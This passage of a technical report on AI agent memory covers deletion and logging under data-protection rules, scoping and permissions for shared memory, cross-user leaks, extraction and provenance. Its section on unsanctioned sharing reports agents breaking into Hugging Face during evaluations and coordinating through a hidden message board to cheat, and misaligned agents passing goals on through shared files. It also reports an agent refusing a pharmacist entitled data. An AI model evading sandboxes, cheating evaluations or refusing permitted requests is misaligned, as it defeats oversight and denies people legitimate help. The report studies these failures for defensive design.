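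The AEPD accepts this argument. It describes logs as a data protection measure in themselves, because they allow audits and deter abuse, and it wants records of the information an agent processed and the services it used. It also warns that logs can turn into surveillance of employees who use the agent, leak in a breach, or end up as training data. When one language model serves several departments, its log collects prompts from all of them, so a single file may link a person's sick leave to their customer complaints.

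The dispute over ChatGPT adds an argument to each side. A court can obtain logs that a company keeps for its own purposes, but Stein held that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the logs' relevance. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he relied on the limit of 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details and a protective order. Wang had rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs.

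But deletion can destroy evidence that someone else needs. *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*, by Crane-Newman in the New York Daily News, itself a plaintiff, reports that in July 2026 the newspapers asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of destroying millions of chat histories. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade the privacy of uninvolved people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). An operator that cannot document what it deleted, when and under which policy will find such an accusation hard to answer, whether or not it is true.

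Several measures ease the conflict but don't remove it. The most useful is to separate events from content. The AEPD recommends that shared components such as the language model log only each request's origin and type, while each department keeps the content in its own log under its own rules. For the assistant, an event log could record that the user deleted entry 4817 on 1 June and that the read path returned nothing on 10 June. That would settle most of the amoxicillin case without naming a drug. It would not help in a dispute over whether entry 4817 had contained "penicillin" or "peanuts".

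Pseudonymisation, which the AEPD also recommends, replaces names with codes. This limits the damage if someone glances at the data or part of it leaks. The data is still personal under the GDPR, because someone holds the key linking codes to names, and people often identify themselves in the text of a conversation by mentioning a street, an employer or a rare illness.

If the system encrypts each user's data with a separate key, destroying that key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once, including those on old backup tapes. This works for deleting a whole account, but not for deleting a single entry unless every entry has its own key. Any summary or log that the software wrote under another key or in plain text remains readable.

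When an operator has to keep data, it can at least restrict its use. For example, OpenAI said it would use the data in its locked store for the court case only to meet legal obligations. An agent's read path should not include such a store, or the deleted allergy could turn up in a conversation again.

### Facts to document

For each place where an agent's memories end up, a memory description needs these facts:

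- **Location:** the company, the service and the country that hold the copy, including the model provider's logs. The country matters because the GDPR requires safeguards for transfers abroad.
- **Format:** the type of storage and, for a vector index, whether the original text sits beside the embeddings.
- **Encryption:** which copies the system encrypts, who holds the keys, and whether a key covers an entry, a user or the whole database.
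- **Derived copies:** every summary, embedding, cache, log and backup, with the process that makes it and whether it carries the identifier of the original entry. Any use of conversations for training belongs here too.
- **Retention:** the period for each copy and the event that starts the clock, since "30 days" may run from the conversation, the last use or the deletion. Exceptions for legal holds should state which plans and regions they affect.
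- **Reach of deletion:** what each control removes (deleting an entry, a chat or the account), what it leaves, when the last copy disappears, and what stops the system from creating the entry again.

An assessor with access to the system can check the last item with an invented fact. They tell the agent about an allergy to a made-up drug, wait until the drug's name appears in the summary, and delete the entry. After the next weekly job runs, they search every store for the name. A made-up name is easy to find and cannot have come from anywhere else.

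## Who shares a memory and who can read or change it

A memory's scope is the set of sessions, users, projects or agents that share it. Permissions determine what each of them can do with the entries. An entry about a penicillin allergy does little harm in an assistant that only the allergic person uses. But if a whole office uses the assistant, the entry may turn up in a colleague's conversation, and the colleague may be able to change or delete it.

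### Levels of scope

Suppose an architecture firm gives its staff a shared assistant, and Lena and Omar use it while they renovate a school. The table lists the scopes from narrowest to widest.

| Scope | Example | Usual owner | Harm if the boundary fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | the full result of one search in the staff directory | the software that runs the agent | a home phone number ends up in a later email |
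| Session | "Be blunt in this letter" | the user in that conversation | the next letter, to a client, is blunt too |
| User | "Lena has physiotherapy on Tuesdays" | Lena | colleagues learn about her health |
| Project | "The school wants a slate roof" | the project lead | the assistant specifies slate for a different building |
| Agent | "The planning portal rejects files over 20 MB", learned by an agent that files permits | the team that runs the agent | another agent applies the limit to a portal that has none |
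| Organisation | the firm's hourly rates | management | a competitor that uses the same memory service sees the rates |
| Several agents | a task list that the design, cost and scheduling agents share | whoever runs the group, which is often unclear | one agent's mistake becomes the starting point for the others |

These levels overlap. Lena works on several projects, and the school project may include an engineer from another firm.

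The phrase "agent memory" doesn't make clear who shares the memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) defines agent-local memory as visible to only one agent. But if all thirty employees use the permit agent, an entry that only this agent can read may still reach all thirty. *Agentic AI Frameworks* (Derouiche, Brahmi and Mazeni, 2025), which compares toolkits for building agents, lists "agent-level memory" for CrewAI and memory shared "across agent instances" for Google's ADK, but a reader can't tell from either phrase whose data can mix.

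### Separate stores and filtered searches

A namespace is a label that assigns an entry to a scope, such as "user: Lena" or "project: school". In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) propose that agents search only the active namespace by default. They add that isolation has to apply to merging, publishing, deleting and auditing entries, as well as storing and searching them. A tenant is one customer of a service that holds many customers' data, in this case the architecture firm. Tenant isolation keeps the firm's entries away from the service's other customers.

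Software can enforce a boundary by giving each user or project a separate store, or by pooling all the entries and filtering them. Suppose Omar asks when the team can visit the site. If the filter runs after the search, the software takes the 20 entries closest to his question and then removes those he may not read. If 19 of them are colleagues' private notes, Omar gets one result, even if useful project entries ranked 21st and 22nd. A filter inside the search avoids this, because the software picks the 20 closest entries only from those he may read.

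A more serious weakness of a pool is that software can reach it by several routes, and programmers have to filter each one. The software can search, open an entry by its identifier, export an account or run a weekly summary, and any route without a filter returns anybody's entries. If Omar's session can open only his own store and the project's, a forgotten filter doesn't expose Lena's store. The software still has to identify Omar correctly, or it will open the wrong store.

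*Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that a memory system called AgentMemory failed the benchmark's test of isolation between users, and that a later bug report found its shared search function did not filter by agent. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues that traced leaks between users to a pooled search. In experiments with invented users, separate stores, a filter on ownership, and an ownership check on the text that the search returned each blocked that path on their own.

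Margalit and colleagues tested their own live commercial service, MemClaw. They set up 24 agents in four groups within one tenant. One agent in each group wrote two secrets, one for its group and one for itself, and then every agent searched for every secret. Of the 164 searches that should have found nothing, 72 (44%) returned the secret. In another experiment, 80 searches from outside a group found none of its new entries, so the leak rate depends heavily on the set-up.

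A separate problem was that the software checked only the tenant when an agent opened an entry by its identifier, so an agent whose credentials covered only its own group could open another group's entry. The operator fixed this the next day, and 36 repeat attempts all failed. Margalit and colleagues conclude that tenant isolation held throughout, although they ran all four of their main experiments from a single tenant.

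Even a perfect filter depends on correct labels. *AIM* (2026) proposes a system in which a language model labels each entry as private or shared, so that users don't have to, and the search index strictly enforces the label. If the model mislabels an entry about Lena's physiotherapy as shared, the index will make it available to Omar.

### Who may do what

Six permissions matter for a shared store. Reading an entry means seeing it or getting answers based on it, and writing means adding new entries. Correcting an entry changes what the agent does for everyone who shares it, and deleting it removes it for all of them. Exporting takes a copy out of the system, and the other permissions no longer apply to that copy. Approving means deciding whether a proposed entry takes effect.

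Lena leads the school project and has written "The school wants a slate roof" in its shared store. The matrix shows one reasonable way to assign permissions for this store. The scheduling agent, a second agent, plans site visits.

| | Lena | Omar | Administrator | Developer | Assistant | Scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | yes | yes | with a recorded reason | no | when a project member asks | entries about dates |
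| Write | yes | yes | no | no | may propose | no |
| Correct | any entry | own entries | no | no | may propose | no |
| Delete | any entry | own entries | any entry, on request | no | no | no |
| Export | any entry | own entries | for legal requests | no | no | no |
| Approve | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

On Thursday the school tells Omar that it wants zinc instead of slate. He can't correct Lena's entry, so he adds "The school wants a zinc roof". Until Lena corrects hers, the store contains both entries, and a search may return either. If everyone could correct every entry, there would be no such delay, but a mistaken correction by Omar would change the answers Lena gets without her knowing.

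Omar could also ask the assistant to change Lena's entry. If the assistant has full access to the store and the software checks only the assistant's permissions, the change goes through even though Omar has no right to make it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its own broad powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. Margalit and colleagues classify MemClaw's fault this way because the software had identified the agent making the request and then ignored its identity. The usual remedy is to let the assistant do only what both it and the person asking are allowed to do, so here it would propose the change to Lena.

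The developer column contains only "no", but a developer with the database password can perform every action listed in the table. A memory description should therefore state what each person's credentials allow, as well as what the policy allows.

Shared credentials cause a similar problem. *memorywire* (2026) specifies a common format for memory operations, and its review page has separate actions to approve, reject, forget and merge entries. Each action checks which agent an entry belongs to, and every refusal has the same wording, so a person who guesses identifiers can't tell why an attempt failed. But everyone who uses the review page shares one credential. On such a page, the software could not distinguish Lena from Omar, so their columns in the matrix would be the same.

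### How a private fact reaches a colleague

Lena's physiotherapy can reach Omar even if every check on his access works:

1. On Monday Lena writes in a private chat, "No site visits on Tuesdays until June, I have physiotherapy." The assistant saves this in her own namespace.
2. On Sunday a program summarises the week for the school project. It can read every namespace, and it includes Lena's entry because the entry mentions site visits.
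3. The program saves "No site visits on Tuesdays until June (Lena: physiotherapy)" in the project's namespace.
4. Omar asks for a date for the roof inspection. The assistant searches only the entries he may read, finds the summary and tells him that Lena has physiotherapy on Tuesdays.

The fault is in step 3, where the summary gets a wider scope than its source. *Entity-Collision* (2026) reports a real bug of this kind in software that extracts facts from memory entries. If a user named Alice wrote that she was meeting Mallory at 3 pm, the software saved the extracted fact without an owner and therefore treated it as belonging to the whole system. The developers caught the bug before it affected outside users and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner from the original entry.

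A summary usually has several sources, so copying one owner is not enough. A safe default is to let someone read the summary only if they may read every source:

readers(summary) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

Lena and Omar can both read the project's own entries, but only Lena can read the physiotherapy entry. A summary that draws on both is limited to people who can read all of those entries, so Omar can't open it, although he needs to know that site visits can't happen on Tuesdays. It would be better to summarise only the project's entries and ask Lena to approve a separate entry that says "No site visits on Tuesdays until June".

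Some research systems enforce finer distinctions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Collaborative Memory, by Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), which can set access by role and by individual field. With field-level access, Omar could see the day of an absence but not the reason. ShareMem, from *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), shares reusable experience among users and keeps their personal preferences separate. According to the paper's ethics statement, real deployments should still have consent and safeguards against unintended sharing. Reusable experience and personal preferences are hard to separate. For example, "no site visits on Tuesdays" is useful experience for the project, but the pattern results from Lena's medical treatment.

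### Experiments on leaks

In an extraction attack, a person questions an agent to recover what other people have told it. Margalit and colleagues cite MEXTRA, an attack that recovered private exchanges from an agent's memory by asking it questions, without access to the system's internals. The security survey adds ADAM, by Lyu and colleagues (2026), which adapts its questions to the agent's earlier answers.

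*GateMem* (2026) measures how well agents protect a shared memory and how useful they remain. The benchmark has 91 long invented episodes set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with about 13 people in each. Across the episodes, people ask the agent 2,218 questions. The agent has the asker's identity and the access rules, and it must answer, withhold protected details, or treat deleted information as gone. The table gives results for GPT-5.4 with three kinds of memory.

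| Memory | Hospital: permitted questions answered | Hospital: access failures | Office: permitted questions answered | Office: access failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 91.4% | 10.4% | 89.6% | 33.9% |
| Search without access rules | 64.8% | 25.0% | 74.0% | 29.8% |
| Search with access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 76.0% | 19.9% |

An access failure is a leak or a full answer where the agent should have refused or left something out. In the hospital episodes, adding access rules to the search more than halved the failures, but the agent also answered far fewer legitimate questions. One agent with access rules refused to tell a pharmacist a patient's current medication, which the pharmacist was entitled to know. In the office episodes, the rules reduced failures and the agent answered no fewer legitimate questions, so the trade-off depends on the setting.

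Some leaks occurred in answers that the agent had labelled as redacted. In one case, a relative asked whether the patient named Ortega had the dermatology chart or the chart for a sexually transmitted infection. An agent using the memory system A-Mem replied that Ortega had the infection chart.

A remembered fact can also do harm when it reaches someone who is allowed to know it but doesn't need it for the task. CIMemories, by Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), covers this problem for one person's data. *PiSAs*, by Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), reports that CIMemories found that violations increased as an assistant carried out more tasks with the same stored facts.

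Gupta and colleagues extended the question to teams. For each fact in 265 workplace scenarios, they recorded whether the task required it and which team members were allowed to know it. In most of their tests, each user had an agent, and the agents had to exchange information to reach a decision. Every scenario could be solved without violating the limits on who could know what. With eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, 80% to 100% of these multi-agent runs either violated those limits or missed a necessary fact.

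They then gave each agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a private memory and access to a shared one that all the agents could read and write. The share of needed facts that the agents collected rose by 14 to 25 percentage points. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user's side also rose, from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. The agents sent fewer messages, and many of the leaks occurred through memory instead. The software kept the private memories separate, so most of the increase in leaks probably came from agents saving restricted facts in the shared memory.

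The PiSAs percentages overstate what a single user would notice. A fact counted as exposed if, in any of three runs, it reached a store that the wrong user's agent could read, even if the user never saw it. Annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels for who may know a fact in 80.6% of cases. The memory lasted for only one run, so the experiment tested sharing but not long-term storage.

In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues gave a single agent access to everything and checked which facts it leaked. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never included personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it included 35.7% of private details attached to something the task did require, such as the medical reason for an absence. Lena's physiotherapy is this kind of detail, so an instruction to leave out irrelevant personal information would probably not protect it.

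### Contamination between users

When users share a memory store, the agent can also give one user a wrong answer because of what another told it, even if no secret is revealed. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an agent that answers questions about hospital databases. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent stores the exchange. A later user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets a count for the past 12 months.

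The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. Some redefined a term, some changed how the agent processed data (by rounding costs, for example), and others set a procedure. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, could solve without it. They ran each pair three times. With the convention in the shared memory, the results were wrong in 60% of runs on one hospital database and 71% on another. In a simulated Slack workspace, where all users shared one conversation history, the figure was 57%.

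Yang, Li and colleagues designed the conventions to conflict with the later tasks, so their results don't estimate how often contamination happens in an ordinary office. GPT-4o is also an old model. But the experiment shows that access control alone cannot solve the problem, since every user was allowed to read the shared entries. Users may also not notice the failures, because on the second hospital database 98% of them were confident wrong answers and 2% were missing answers.

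Yang, Li and colleagues also tried cleaning entries before the agent stored them. Another model call removed personal conventions from each record or, if it could not separate them safely, stored nothing. This reduced contamination from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33% on the hospital databases. The hospital agent also stored code from earlier answers. The cleaning step removed the sentence about rounding costs but left the rounding in the code, which the agent then reused.

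The researchers suggest storing the user, task and scope with each entry, and checking that the entry still applies before the agent reuses it for someone else. At the architecture firm, the entry would show that "last year" meant the past 12 months in Lena's fee report, so the assistant should not assume it means the same in Omar's.

### When agents share more than the design allows

The scope in a design document covers the memory system, but an agent with tools can also leave information in shared folders, code repositories, calendars and message boards, where other agents may find it. These places then serve as persistent memory, like a company wiki that an agent can edit. The security survey describes experiments in which researchers switched off the memory interface for agents with misaligned goals, and some of the agents passed their goals on through shared files instead.

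A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat in the evaluation, although they ran in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models communicated through unauthorised channels.

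A memory description based on the design of those sandboxes would have listed each agent as the only user of its memory, when about 1,200 agents were sharing information. The description should therefore list every place where an agent can write, including places outside the memory system, and the people and agents who can read each one. An agent's credentials and network access are better evidence for this list than its instructions, though technical controls can also fail, as they did in the July incident.

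For the architecture firm, the list would include the office calendar. Suppose the assistant adds an event called "Lena, physiotherapy" to keep her Tuesdays free. The scheduling agent cannot open Lena's memory entries, but it reads the calendar every morning and copies the events into its own memory. When Omar asks it to suggest a date, it can tell him why Lena is away. An administrator can look for such routes by adding a made-up appointment in a test account and, the next day, asking every agent about it from a colleague's account.

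## How memories are written and retrieved

An agent's memory can mislead its user even when no one else can read it. The software may save something the user never said, or save a fact correctly and then fail to retrieve it when it is needed. Both errors can occur without an attacker, and each arises at a particular step of the write path or the read path.

### From a remark to a permanent preference

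Suppose Nadia uses an assistant that books train tickets. In March she writes, "Get me a train to Lyon on Friday, first class please, I have to finish a presentation on the way." The assistant offers the 9:04, she replies "Perfect", and the conversation ends. The table shows how her request moves through the write path.

| Step | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | starts an extraction job because the session has ended | a language model receives the whole conversation |
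| Selection | has the model pick out what may be useful later | "first class please, I have to finish a presentation on the way" |
| Rewriting | has the model turn this into a short statement that makes sense on its own | "Nadia prefers first class" |
| Merging | looks for similar entries and finds "Nadia prefers trains to planes" | "Nadia prefers to travel by train, in first class" |
| Contradictions | looks for entries that conflict with the new one | none |
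| Storage | saves the text, its embedding and the date | a permanent entry |

In July Nadia asks for tickets to Marseille for herself and her three children, and the assistant books four first-class seats. The error began at the rewriting step, which turned a request about one journey into something she "prefers" and dropped the reason for it. The merging step then combined this mistake with a preference that Nadia really has. AAIF gives a similar example from programming, in which a user who chooses Python for one prototype has not expressed a permanent preference for it.

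The trigger affects how easily this happens. If Nadia had written "Remember that I like first class", she would have chosen the words and known about the entry. An agent with a tool for saving notes may write one mid-task, before it is clear whether she will change her mind. An extraction job runs later and can take her corrections into account, but nobody asked for the entry, and she may never find out about it.

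Systems also differ in how they select what to store. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) describes a system called Nemori that saves an episode only if it is surprising given what is already stored. Another system, Memory-R1, trains a model to choose whether to add, update, delete or do nothing for each new item, and rewards it when later answers are correct. Because a trained policy like this has no written rule to copy into a memory description, the developer has to describe it through test results.

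### Merging and contradictions

*H-Mem* (2026) prints the full prompt its software uses to merge entries. A merged entry needs at least two distinct sources, and the model may combine only entries about the same subject and attribute. If the evidence conflicts, the model must record the conflict instead of choosing a side. These rules would have kept Nadia's request for first class apart from her preference for trains. They would not have prevented the problem with her holiday if she had asked for first class on two business trips, since two sources are enough. Hu and colleagues call the general risk "information smoothing", the loss of exceptions when software condenses many events into one statement.

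When a fact changes, the software can overwrite the old entry, keep both, or keep both with dates. Suppose Nadia moves from Paris to Lille. If the software overwrites "Paris", the assistant can't explain the fares on her expenses from February, when she still lived there. Graphiti, a graph memory, stores when each fact became true and when it stopped being true, so a question about February returns Paris. Dated versions can also confuse the agent, however. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) found that a store with explicit dated versions scored 72 out of 81 in one test, while a store that kept the history in ordinary prose scored 79. The dated store had returned old values along with the current ones.

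The order of the steps also matters. In MemClaw, the commercial service that Margalit and colleagues tested, the check for duplicates could reject a contradictory entry before the software could replace the old one. If the stored entry is "Nadia lives in Paris", such a system might discard "Nadia lives in Lille" as a duplicate because the two sentences are so similar.

Some systems also change entries that the conversation didn't mention. When A-MEM adds a note, it links the note to similar ones and rewrites the descriptions and tags of those older notes, according to Sheverev and colleagues. An investigator who compares only new entries with the day's conversations would miss these changes.

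### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where an entry came from, when, and through which process. For Nadia's entry, it would show a single conversation in March, her exact words, and that a model inferred the preference. If the read path included this record, the model would have reason to ask her in July which class she wanted.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends storing seven things with each entry: the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced it, a confidence level and its update history. It also separates observations from inferences. For example, "Nadia asked for first class on 12 March" is an observation, and it stays true even if she wants something else in July.

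A summary is new text, so provenance survives summarising only if the software carries it over. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a deployed system that merged lessons an agent had learned and used the number of supporting cases to decide which lessons to keep. An early version of the merging step rebuilt each lesson's metadata from a fixed list of fields that did not include this number. The software therefore dropped it without any error message, along with a label that another team relied on. A separate bug counted some cases twice. The developers now compare the total support before and after each merge, and they keep the original wording of any lesson that the model leaves out of its merged version.

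What an agent is entitled to do can also depend on the source of a memory. Suppose the store contains "Nadia may spend up to €500 per trip". The assistant can book a €450 ticket if this comes from her employer's travel policy, but it should ask first if it guessed the limit from her past bookings. If the store doesn't record the source, the assistant can't tell the two cases apart. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, which keeps the claim and the later task the same and varies only the authority of the source.

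One remedy is to require a link from every stored claim to the passage that supports it, as *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) proposes. But the links may be incomplete. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) audited 400 entries that memory software had written from two collections of test conversations. When the passages cited for an entry did not support it, a search of the earlier conversation found the missing support in nearly 60% of cases. After that search, about a fifth of all the entries still lacked adequate support.

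### Checking an entry before saving it

In two-stage writing, the software drafts an entry and verifies it before the agent can use it. The check is usually another call to a language model, which compares the draft with the conversation. Liu and Zhao split each draft into the claims that must all hold for it to be true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence that the user moved, got the job, and moved because of it. For "Nadia prefers first class", a verifier would need evidence that she wants first class in general, not only for the trip to Lyon.

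Liu and Zhao got discouraging results when they tested three open-weight models as verifiers on 391 entries, of which 313 had support in the conversation and 78 did not. Across the models and settings, between 59% and 89% of the unsupported entries got through. With the most detailed check, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 90.7% of the supported entries but also 76.9% of the unsupported ones. It rejected about 29 supported entries and about 18 unsupported ones, so the unsupported share of the store fell only from 20% to about 17%. Asking a verifier to check additional details could make it reject more valid entries, even though those details were all true. These models are fairly small, and a stronger one may do better at a higher price per entry.

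The check also takes time. The agent can't use the draft until the check finishes, so a user who opens a new conversation a minute later may have to repeat what they just said. If a person has to approve entries, the wait could last days.

A second stage can also improve what the first one selected, even if it doesn't check whether the facts are true. Spencer compared a writer that extracts facts in a single model call with one that extracts facts and then curates them. The two-stage writer preserved 84.5% of the facts, against 74.6% for the single call, and made about half as many errors. Agents later failed 24% of the questions that depended on a badly written fact and 2% of those that depended on a clean one. However, the two systems differed in more than the second stage, and Spencer tested them on invented users.

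Asking the user takes less work. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) lets the model save a remembered item permanently, use it only for now, verify it, or ask the user about it. Nadia could have settled this in March by answering "Should I always book first class?" The paper tests only whether models pick the right option and leaves the effect on a memory store in use to future research. *Retention Consequence in Lifecycle Memory Control* (2026) describes another design, StageMem, which starts every entry in a temporary tier and promotes it only when its confidence and strength pass set thresholds.

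### How an agent finds an entry

The simplest way to retrieve memories is to load the same entries at the start of every session. This doesn't depend on a search, but the entries take up space in the context window even when they are irrelevant, and long files need a cut-off, such as the 200-line limit in Claude Code's auto memory. Most larger stores keep entries outside the context window until a search selects them.

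The user's message is often a poor search query. In an example from Du, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may share no words or obvious meaning with the question. Some systems therefore have the model rewrite the question first, or run several searches and combine the results. Similarity search with embeddings is also weak on exact strings such as booking references, version numbers and error codes, for which keyword search works better. Sheverev and colleagues tested memory systems on questions about 252 papers on Transformer neural networks, and adding keyword search to embedding search improved the answers more than any other change they made.

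The amount of text a search returns can affect results more than the design of the store. In a second test, on 81 papers about AI memory, Graphiti came first, but it returned up to 2.6 million characters per question. When the researchers limited every system to about 30,000 characters, Graphiti scored 5.27 out of ten, while a plain search of the papers scored 7.25 and the researchers' own system 7.19. Developers who report a benchmark score without the amount of text retrieved omit a major influence on that score.

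If the agent stores both summaries and the original records, it can start with the summaries. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a step in which a model decides whether the summaries contain the answer explicitly. If they don't, the system runs a slower, deeper search. Nadia's assistant could use this approach to look up what she actually wrote in March.

### Ranking three entries

An early scoring rule, still widely imitated, comes from Generative Agents, a 2023 experiment in which a language model controlled 25 characters in a simulated town. Each character had a long list of observations, and the software ranked them with a weighted sum:

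score = w₁ × recency + w₂ × importance + w₃ × relevance

An entry's recency score falls exponentially with time. The language model rates the importance of each observation from 1 to 10. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the query. The software scales all three scores to a common range, then takes their weighted sum. Sheverev and colleagues report that the released code sets every weight to 1.

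Suppose Nadia's assistant uses this rule and returns the two highest-scoring entries. The numbers below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1, for her request for four tickets to Marseille.

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score, all weights 1 | Score, importance weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nadia prefers first class" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| "Yesterday's train to Lyon was late" | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
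| "Nadia's son Sami uses a wheelchair" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

With equal weights, the model receives the entries about first class and the late train, and books seats without a wheelchair space. When importance counts double, the entry about Sami's wheelchair moves from last place to first, and the one about the late train is no longer returned. Returning three entries instead of two would also have worked here, but not in a store with three hundred. Neither change removes the mistaken preference for first class.

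The model assigns the importance rating when it writes the entry. If it had rated the wheelchair 2 out of 10 during a conversation about something else, the entry would have ranked lower in every later search. An entry that could cause harm if it isn't retrieved is safer in the part of memory that always loads.

### When memory and the current request disagree

The selected entries reach the model as text, alongside the developer's standing instructions and the user's latest message. The model has no built-in rule for settling conflicts among them, so developers have to label the entries and state which kind of text takes precedence. If Nadia writes "second class this time", her message should override the stored preference. But newer information should not always take precedence. In AAIF's example, a recent speculative note should not override an older decision that the project has approved.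 *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends that retrieval supply the provenance and freshness of each entry, which a model would need to apply those rules.

How the entries are presented also matters. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) gave models stored memories of a user's mistaken view on a moral question. The models gave up a correct answer and adopted the user's view in 31.2% of cases when the prompt presented the entries as memories, and in 20.0% when it presented them as chat history. Position probably matters too, since models recall material in the middle of a long input less reliably. A memory description should therefore include the exact text that surrounds the entries.

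### Invented, missing and outdated entries

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured errors at each step, not just in the final answers. They generated life histories for 20 invented users and about 1,500 rounds of conversation for each. They listed nearly 15,000 facts that a memory system should save or update during these conversations. GPT-4o then compared each system's entries with the list.

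| Memory system | Facts saved | Accuracy of the saved entries | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| Zep | not measurable | not measurable | 47.3% | 55.5% |

Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The overall error rates are more informative. The systems changed an entry to something false in at most about 1% of updates, but all except MemOS missed more than half of the updates. Chen and colleagues attribute the missed updates mainly to extraction, since a system can't update a fact it never saved.

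A system that saves more can also save more errors. The researchers had the assistant make false claims about the user, which the user neither confirmed nor denied. MemOS ignored only 44.9% of them, while Memobase, which saved much less overall, ignored 80.8%. In a longer version with irrelevant conversations mixed in, Mem0 saved only 3.2% of the facts. MemOS saved 81.9%, but the accuracy of its entries fell to 43.8%.

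Some facts become outdated without anyone contradicting them. If Nadia mentions that she has sold her flat in Paris, the entry "Nadia lives in Paris" may no longer be true, even though she never said she had moved. According to AAIF, the STALE benchmark tests such cases with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly. Models sometimes identified a fact as out of date but still acted on it.

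### Excessive personalisation and agreement with the user

Accurate memory entries can also distort answers. In an example from *OP-Bench* (2026), the memory records that a user works for an electric vehicle company. The user asks whether everyone should switch to electric cars immediately, "since electric cars produce zero emissions in all cases". The premise is false regardless of who asks, so the user's job should not affect the answer. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where stored beliefs or attributes bias an answer towards the user's views when it should be neutral and factual.

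Bensal and colleagues measured how much a memory system adds to this tendency. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or a moral question, then asked the model a question to which that misconception gives the wrong answer. The model received either the full conversation or the entries that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2. "Switched" is the share of questions that the model answered correctly without any history but answered with the user's mistaken view when given the conversation or the extracted entries.

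| What the model received | Moral questions: correct | Moral questions: switched | Science and medicine: switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 94.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Full conversation | 89.7% | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Entries from Zep | 78.6% | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Entries from MemOS | 62.3% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Entries from Mem0 | 55.7% | 41.2% | 3.5% |

Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 entries, or 47 tokens, on the moral questions. So a sentence or two had a far larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. Bensal and colleagues attribute this mainly to extraction, which keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's reply. In another comparison, whether the assistant supported the misconception or argued against it made almost no difference with Mem0 (43.7% and 42.1%), presumably because its entries left out the argument. When users admitted their mistake in their own words, the rate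 fell to 6.9%.

The moral questions came from a dataset of dilemmas on which most people agree, so the effect does not reflect moral controversy. But because the researchers planted a misconception in every conversation, the percentages don't predict how often ordinary users would get a worse answer.

Three changes to Mem0 lowered the rate on moral questions from 41.0%. Adding a warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions lowered it to 26.5%, including the assistant's messages in the extraction lowered it to 20.3%, and replacing extracted facts with a prose summary of the conversation lowered it to 12.8%. The last two changes also slightly improved factual recall on a separate benchmark. However, including the assistant's messages often caused Mem0 to record the misconception and the correction as a single contradictory opinion of the user, which is a failure of provenance.

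### Drift as experience accumulates

An agent that saves its own answers can later retrieve them as if they were evidence. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes an extreme case. A user asked what their last name was before they changed it. The correct answer was Johnson, but the store contained an earlier wrong answer, "20", and several later entries that repeated it. The five highest-ranked results all contained "20", and none contained the correction. Thirty sessions later, the agent still answered "20", although it had saved nothing new in the meantime.

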